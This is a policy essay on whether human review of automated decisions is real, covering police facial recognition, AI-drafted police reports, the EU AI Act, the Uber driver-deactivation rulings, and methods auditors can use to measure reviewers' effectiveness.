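In November 2026 the government promised a law specifically on police use of facial recognition. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police will be able to use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. Forces will have to follow a legal code of practice and use only technology that has passed independent tests for bias. A new watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules.

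Twelve rights groups want more, including approval of each live deployment by a judge or an independent authority (Computer Weekly's *Civil society*). The biometrics commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plan but asked who would judge whether each use of the technology is effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources (Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*). The Police Reform Bill is expected to include these rules. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened a wider inquiry into police technology on 25 November.

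The announcement requires tests of the software but mentions no tests of the officers who check its matches. It quotes Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who supports the technology "with a real police officer making the final decision a human one".

### Can officers tell when a match is wrong?

South Wales Police had relied on the same argument in *Bridges*, saying that an officer reviewed each match before anyone acted on it. The Court of Appeal held that this review didn't satisfy the force's equality duty, which required it to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges pointed out that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying someone.

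In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues gave people candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the searches for adults. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students, which suggests that practice alone doesn't help much. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points.

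The task is hard because the software has already picked out the faces that look most like the suspect. Two strangers are usually easy to tell apart, but it may be hard to tell a suspect from the most similar face among 19 million photos. A more accurate algorithm could even make the operator's job harder, because its wrong candidates would resemble the suspect more closely.

An officer on the street compares a photo with a live person instead. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers did this and accepted 14 per cent of photos that showed somebody else. If a police officer made errors at the same rate on the ten false alerts in the example, she would wrongly stop 1.4 people on average. Even if she also stopped everyone the software had matched correctly, about a third of her stops would be mistakes. For nine in ten of her stops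 to be correct, she would have to reject 97 per cent of the false alerts. She would probably do worse than the passport officers, because everyone who sets off a false alert resembles someone on the watchlist.

Knowing that the software has found a match can also affect what people see. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some first learned that a person or a computer had judged the faces to belong to the same person or to different people. Their ratings moved towards that judgment, whichever source it came from. They were no worse at telling faces apart, but they needed less resemblance to call a pair a match if a person or computer had already called it one.

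The software confused Thompson with his brother, who was on the watchlist, and officers threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints (CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*). Thompson says that he showed them bank cards and a passport, and that they held him for 30 minutes. Brothers can look alike to people as well as to software, so comparing the faces again was unlikely to establish who he was. The passport was a different kind of evidence. Officers can't accept every document without question, because a wanted person may carry a false one, but they could have checked his passport before threatening to arrest him.

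The 2014 experiment found very large differences in accuracy between individual officers, unrelated to their experience or training, and some were highly accurate. Testing officers on pairs of lookalikes and giving the task to the best would probably improve a force's accuracy more than another training course.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. They held him for about 30 hours. Michigan's state police had run a blurred still from the shop's video through face recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photo of Williams. Detectives put his photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out. She hadn't witnessed the theft, only watched the video.

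Several people had the authority to stop this. An analyst chose the candidate, a detective built the line-up, the contractor identified him, and officials approved a warrant. But they all relied, directly or indirectly, on one resemblance between two images. The contractor's choice looked like independent confirmation, but she had only compared the same faces that the software had.

Detroit police made a similar mistake in 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition matches. The true number is probably higher, since some people may never learn that software led the police to them.

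Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024. The settlement requires the police to change how they use the technology:

- They may not arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a line-up that directly follows one.
- They need independent and reliable evidence linking a person to the crime before they put him in a line-up.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
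- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

A court can enforce the agreement for four years. The rule on line-ups is the most valuable part, because it stops the police from presenting one piece of evidence as two. If the software matched Williams because he resembles the thief, a witness may pick him for the same reason. Evidence that his phone was near the shop, or that he had sold one of the watches, wouldn't depend on his face.

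Detroit accepted that the rule will sometimes protect a guilty person when the video is the only evidence. In Britain, the Home Office likewise treats matches from the Police National Database (PND) as intelligence, not evidence, and expects investigators to look for corroboration. Wilding and Boffey found that, by November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND searches, though nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match. Alvi Choudhury has since planned a claim against Thames Valley Police.

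A corroboration rule of this kind works better for retrospective searches than for live cameras. A detective can spend a week looking for evidence, but an officer on the street who waits for it will lose sight of the person. The police could instead limit what officers may do after a live alert, for example to a brief identity check, and allow an arrest only if something other than the person's face confirms the match.

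### Two people to confirm a match

By contrast, Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification, which includes picking people out of a crowd by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, this requirement will apply from December 2027.

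A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each accepts 14 per cent of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will accept about 2 per cent (0.14 × 0.14). If the second always agrees with the first, both will accept 14 per cent.

Reviewers who never speak to each other will still share some errors, because some pairs of faces are hard for everyone. If half the false matches are easy to reject and each reviewer accepts 2 per cent of them, while the other half are close lookalikes and each accepts 26 per cent, then each reviewer accepts 14 per cent of false matches overall. Both reviewers accept 6.8 per cent of the lookalikes and 3.4 per cent of all false matches, compared with 2 per cent if every false match were equally hard.

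Two reviewers who see the same high score are even less independent, since the score can push both towards "yes". If the second also sees the first one's answer, that can push her further. The Act requires separate verification but doesn't say that reviewers must work without seeing the score or each other's answers. Its preamble explains that the system's operator can be one of the two, and that it could be enough for the system to record their checks separately in its logs.

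To make the second review independent, a deployer could hide the score and the first reviewer's answer from the second reviewer. It could also plant pairs of lookalikes known to be different people. This would take time, and requiring two approvals also means rejecting more correct matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 per cent of correct matches and their errors are independent, together they reject 19 per cent.

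The two-person requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A national legislature could therefore let one police officer decide alone, while a shopping centre that identified visitors by their faces would need two people, assuming its system was otherwise lawful. The argument for letting one officer decide is much stronger when a kidnapper is about to leave a station than in a retrospective search, where the second check might delay an arrest by an hour.

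Other parts of the Act still limit the police. Since February 2025 it has banned them from using real-time face recognition in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime. They generally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first. The Act also bars them from basing a decision solely on the system's output if the decision has an adverse legal effect on someone. But a token check by one officer could arguably satisfy that rule.

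### Police reports that software drafts

Officers can also have the final say over the wording of a report drafted by AI. In 2024 Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, launched Draft One, a tool that uses a language model to draft reports from body-camera audio. The officer fills in the gaps, edits the text and signs it. Prosecutors use such reports to decide whether to charge someone, and because most criminal cases in the United States end in a guilty plea, often nobody questions the officer about the report in court.

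Some errors in AI-drafted police reports are easy to catch, such as a draft in Heber City, Utah, which stated that an officer had turned into a frog because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Smaller errors are more dangerous. If a man reached for his phone but the draft has him reaching for his waistband, an officer who was tense at the time may accept that version and later remember it that way. In 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police it wouldn't accept reports written with AI. One report it had seen mentioned an officer who wasn't at the scene.

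The main attraction of using AI to help write police reports is that officers would spend less time at a desk, but the evidence for this is mixed at best. *No Man's Hand* (Adams and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial in one US police department, found that AI assistance didn't make report writing significantly faster. Newer tools might, though some of the time saved could come from officers reading less carefully.

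Under California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, a police report written wholly or partly with AI must disclose this and name the program. The officer must sign the report to confirm that she has reviewed its contents and that the facts are true and correct. The police must also keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report, along with a record of who used the program and which recordings it drew on.

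The saved draft matters more than the signature, which adds little by itself because officers already sign their reports. Draft One didn't originally keep its drafts, so a defence lawyer couldn't find out which words came from the software. A lawyer who has the draft, the final report and the recording can see whether the officer corrected a mistake or left it in. A police department can also compare a sample of reports with the recordings and count the errors that officers missed.

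But the law doesn't require a record of how long the officer spent on the draft or what she remembered before she read it. A department could ask her to record a short account in her own words before reading the draft. That would take a few minutes for each report and would show later whether an important detail came from her or from the software.

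## Testing whether the authority is real

An auditor who asks the benefits office whether people make the final decision will probably get a policy saying they do. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, separates three things that organisations all call a "control": the written rule, the mechanism that makes it work, and the evidence that it worked. In the benefits office, the written rule might be "an official reviews every proposed stop". The mechanism includes her screen, her three hours, and software that keeps each claimant in the payment file until she approves the stop. The evidence is the record of what she did in particular cases.

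The auditor can test the mechanism by trying to bypass it. On a copy of the system, he could leave ten proposals unsigned and see whether the system still pays those ten people. He should also check for a "select all" button, which could let a reviewer sign many proposals without reading them.

He could pick some of last month's stopped payments and check what the official saw, how long she spent and what she added in each case. In its guidance, the Dutch data protection authority asks reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). If a hundred files contain no facts the program didn't already have, the reviewers have probably just reread its data. A complete set of records is weak evidence by itself, because an official who approved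 140 stops in eight minutes would also have left a record for each one.

### Two offices with the same override rate

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS comments that this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether the officers judged for themselves. The figure can't settle which, because an override rate mixes three quantities:

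override rate = pk + (1 − p)f

Here p is the program's error rate, k the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of its correct proposals that they wrongly override.

Suppose two offices each handle 10,000 cases with the same program, which is wrong 3 per cent of the time. Both override 3 per cent of its proposals. An auditor plants known errors in both offices, and Office A catches 80 per cent of them while Office B catches 10 per cent. If they catch real errors at the same rates, the results look like this:

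| Out of 10,000 cases | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Program's errors | 300 | 300 |
| Errors caught | 240 | 30 |
| Correct proposals overridden | 60 | 270 |
| Total overrides | 300 | 300 |
| Errors missed | 60 | 270 |
| Wrong final decisions | 120 | 540 |

The last row adds the errors that reviewers missed to the ones they introduced. Review in Office A cuts the number of wrong decisions from 300 to 120. In Office B it raises the number to 540, so claimants there would be better off if nobody reviewed the program. A regulator who saw only the override rates would think the two offices were equally careful.

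A manager who sets a target for overrides makes this worse, because reviewers can meet it by overriding cases at random.

### Finding out what the reviewer adds

A reviewer changes the outcome only when she overrides the program. The auditor can therefore measure her effect by having experienced colleagues decide the overridden cases without seeing the program's proposal or her answer. If each case has only two possible outcomes, she reduces the number of wrong decisions by the number of right overrides minus the number of wrong ones. Office A had 240 right overrides and 60 wrong ones, so review led to 180 fewer wrong decisions. Office B had 30 right and 270 wrong, so review led to 240 more.

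The auditor can do this with a random sample of 50 overrides from each office rather than all 300. At 12 minutes a case, the sample would take ten hours per office, and he could expect to find about 40 correct overrides in A and five in B. This test probably reveals more for the time it takes than any other here. But it relies on the colleagues' answers being right, and they may share the reviewer's blind spots. Counting successful appeals would take less work but would be a worse measure of error, since many wronged claimants never appeal. The comparison also doesn't measure whether claimants felt that somebody had listened to them.

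It also leaves out the errors the reviewer missed. The auditor could look for those in a random sample of approved cases, but they are rare. In 100 approvals he would find about 0.6 errors on average in Office A and 2.8 in Office B, too few to tell the offices apart with confidence. Planted errors solve this problem because the auditor knows where they are.

Airports test baggage screeners with Threat Image Projection, which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends as a model. The software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether she spotted them.

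A planted-error score is imprecise unless it is based on a fair number of planted errors. If reviewers catch eight out of ten, their true rate could plausibly be anything from 44 to 97 per cent. If they catch 40 out of 50, the range narrows to 66 to 90 per cent. With one planted error in every 50 cases, an official who reviews 15 cases a morning would need about 167 mornings to see 50 planted errors, but a team of ten would need about 17. In the short run, the score is therefore more useful for judging an office than one person.

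Planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are if the errors are too obvious, or if staff learn to recognise the invented claimants. The auditor can reduce this risk by copying mistakes from past appeals. But auditors can only plant kinds of error that someone has already thought of, so a high score shows only that reviewers catch familiar kinds. The score may also go out of date when the system changes. Under the EDPS's checklist, organisations should reassess their oversight whenever they update the system, because a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete.

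### Time, penalties and drills

Time per case can rule out a real review but can't prove one. Nobody can read a claimant's file in four seconds, but an official who takes ten minutes may have spent most of that time on the telephone. The average is particularly misleading. If an official spends ten seconds on each of 90 cases and half an hour on each of the other ten, her average is just over three minutes, though 90 people got no review. The auditor should look at the whole distribution and check whether complicated cases take longer than simple ones, because if they don't, the official is probably not reading either kind.

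An auditor can check whether staff are punished for overriding the system by comparing the appraisals, bonuses and contract renewals of those who override often with those of staff who rarely do. A difference isn't proof of punishment, since some frequent overriders may be bad at the job. The treatment of people whose overrides turned out to be right is stronger evidence. An absence of penalties is also hard to interpret, because staff who fear punishment may not override at all. Confidential interviews can help, as can asking when anyone last stopped the whole program and what happened to them.

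Stop drills are the most direct test of control over AI agents, if staff don't know when to expect them. A successful drill shows only that staff could stop the agents they knew about, on that day and in that environment. Even after ten successes in ten unannounced drills, the failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, according to the statistical method used earlier to show that a 5 per cent limit requires 59 clean cases.

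### Uber, Ola and the missing evidence

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with a similar question of proof in April 2023, when it ruled in three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers’ rights including by unfair automated decisions*, several of the companies' decisions met the legal test for automated decision-making, including assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers, calculating the probability of fraud and deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud.

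Uber replied that a risk team in Kraków investigated each case by hand after receiving a signal of possible fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act" (translation from WageIndicator's *April 2023*). No examples or figures emerged of how cases had gone after a driver's first warning and temporary block. Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers' side, notes that the ruling overturned the lower court on this point.

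In Mondaq's terms, Uber described a rule and a mechanism but lacked the evidence. The court could rule against Uber without finding the Kraków team careless, because Uber held all the records and couldn't show that the team had been careful. It might have helped Uber to show how many fraud signals the team received, how many drivers it cleared and how long each investigation took. The judgment leaves open how good those numbers would have had to be.

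In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not complied with the appeal ruling in the case of two drivers, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties (*Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, from the drivers' union ADCU).

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The French regulator, CNIL, had received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary blocks for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent blocks for low ratings. The fine is therefore a warning to companies with no human reviewer, but it doesn't establish how much review is enough for companies whose review is weak.

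Uber calls the fine disproportionate and will appeal. It told Sterling that its policies include human reviews (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Even if they do, the timing of the review matters. If the software blocks a driver's account on Monday and a person restores it on Thursday, the driver has lost three days' income to a decision that no person made.

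### What regulators accept as proof

Under the UK ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person must be involved before the organisation applies the decision and while she can still change it. She needs the authority and discretion to alter it, and enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. She also has to take the relevant data into account. The organisation should keep a record of how she was involved. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because the designers acted long before anyone made a decision about a particular claimant.

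The ICO applies these criteria to every decision, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. Auditing a random tenth of decisions is a sound way to measure a program's error rate, but the other nine-tenths are still solely automated.

The ICO has treated agreement rates as legally relevant since at least 2019, when it said that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs (Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019)). Both conditions are needed because Office A and Office B would both fail a test based on routine agreement alone.

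Many organisations may unknowingly fail this test. Keystone Law (2026) reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment and concluded that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. The guidance went out for consultation as a draft in March 2026 and will inform a statutory code of practice.

The EDPS goes further on method, though it offers advice, not legal interpretation. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it suggests presuming that the system decides by itself. It also wants regular external audits of the human side of the process, including whether reviewers form a view before they see the system's answer. It describes researcher Johann Laux's proposal to build distrust into oversight by having organisations publish their reviewers' test results and rotate the people who audit them. Publication would probably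 do the most good, because an organisation would have trouble describing its reviewers as a safeguard if its published results showed that they caught only 10 per cent of planted errors.

Technical standards could eventually make such measures routine requirements. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act, including one on human oversight. Delays to that work were among the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Once the Commission has formally adopted such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. If the standard requires only a stop button and a training manual, Office B's system could be fully compliant.

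Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard covers an organisation's policies and processes, so a certificate is better evidence that the office has a system for managing its reviewers than that the reviewers catch mistakes.

### Who should answer when the reviewer had no chance

When a bad decision gets through, the reviewer whose name is on it can become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system that other people built. The Straits Times quotes Elish as saying this can happen "accidentally or intentionally", so an auditor shouldn't expect to find a manager who planned it. It is enough that the office gave an official 140 cases, recorded her signature and never asked what she could do in three hours.

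One fair test is whether a competent colleague with the same screen, workload and training would have caught the error. Reviewers can check this without relying on hindsight by planting errors and counting how many each official catches. If everyone in Office B catches about 10 per cent, an official there who misses a real error has done what nearly anyone would have done, and whoever set the workload should be held responsible. If her colleagues catch 80 per cent and she catches 10, there is reason to review her work, though she may have had harder cases or been at the end of a long shift.

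More than one party can be responsible for a failure. Blaming only the system could let reviewers off too easily and give them less reason to read the file. In the Tempe crash, the operator was looking at her phone, and Uber had failed to guard against that. Similarly, a benefits official can be held responsible for ignoring a payslip she had time to read, and her manager for the cases she had no time to open.

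The EDPS wants investigators to look for the root causes of failures. If a controller misses a critical alert, it argues, they should ask why the system let so many alerts pile up, rather than why the controller didn't prevent the failure. This is good advice for preventing the next failure, but the analysis can end with a list of factors and nobody responsible. An organisation that tells claimants "a person makes the final decision" should name an executive accountable for whether that is true.

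### Accountability for the whole system

Some financial regulators would rely mainly on that executive. In May 2026, officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, suggested that overall accountability matters more than a human in the loop. They considered checking individual outputs inadequate (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, told a central banking forum that firms probably can't rely on a person to approve everything their AI agents do (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*).

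Speed is part of their case, since an agent can finish a chain of trades before anyone has read the first. More reviewers would be less help with Breeden's other worry, which is that many firms' agents could respond to the same trigger in the same way, all sell at once and make a fall in prices worse. Each sale might look sensible to the person approving it. Only somebody watching the whole market could see the problem, so the Bank is considering switches that would limit or halt trading across it.

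Firms have made similar arguments. At Bank of England roundtables in late 2025, several participants wanted risk management to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails for whole systems (*Summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). Firms would save money if regulators asked for fewer human checks, so their support is weaker evidence than Breeden's reasoning.

In its final report of October 2026, the FSB as a body still asks financial institutions to define, according to risk, when an agent must get a person's approval (InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026)). It also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents do not reason like humans (PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026)). The FSB's recommendations aren't binding. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority wants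 both human oversight and senior managers who are personally responsible for AI systems (The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026)).

Those who believe that people have a right to a human decision reply that an accountable executive doesn't help a claimant whose payment stops today. The executive usually answers to a regulator months later, and for the system's average performance rather than for individual cases. A program that wrongly stops one payment in a thousand could pass every test of the system as a whole, yet the person it cut off would have had nobody to explain her situation to. Even a very large fine, like Uber's, doesn't by itself return a driver's lost income.

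The two sides are mostly thinking of different decisions. When an agent rebalances a bank's own portfolio, no customer needs a hearing, so it makes sense to rely on limits, monitoring and a responsible executive. When the same bank's software freezes a customer's account, she has a strong claim to have her case reviewed by a person who can unfreeze the account. The ICO gives this as an example of a decision that can be significant. The bank needs an accountable executive for both decisions, but for the frozen account that executive should also have to show that the reviewers actually decide.

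Moving responsibility upwards can also just move the crumple zone. A senior manager who answers for 50 systems, sees one summary a quarter and can't switch any of them off without a committee is in much the same position as the official with 140 cases. The auditor should also ask her what she sees, how long she has to decide, and when she last said no.
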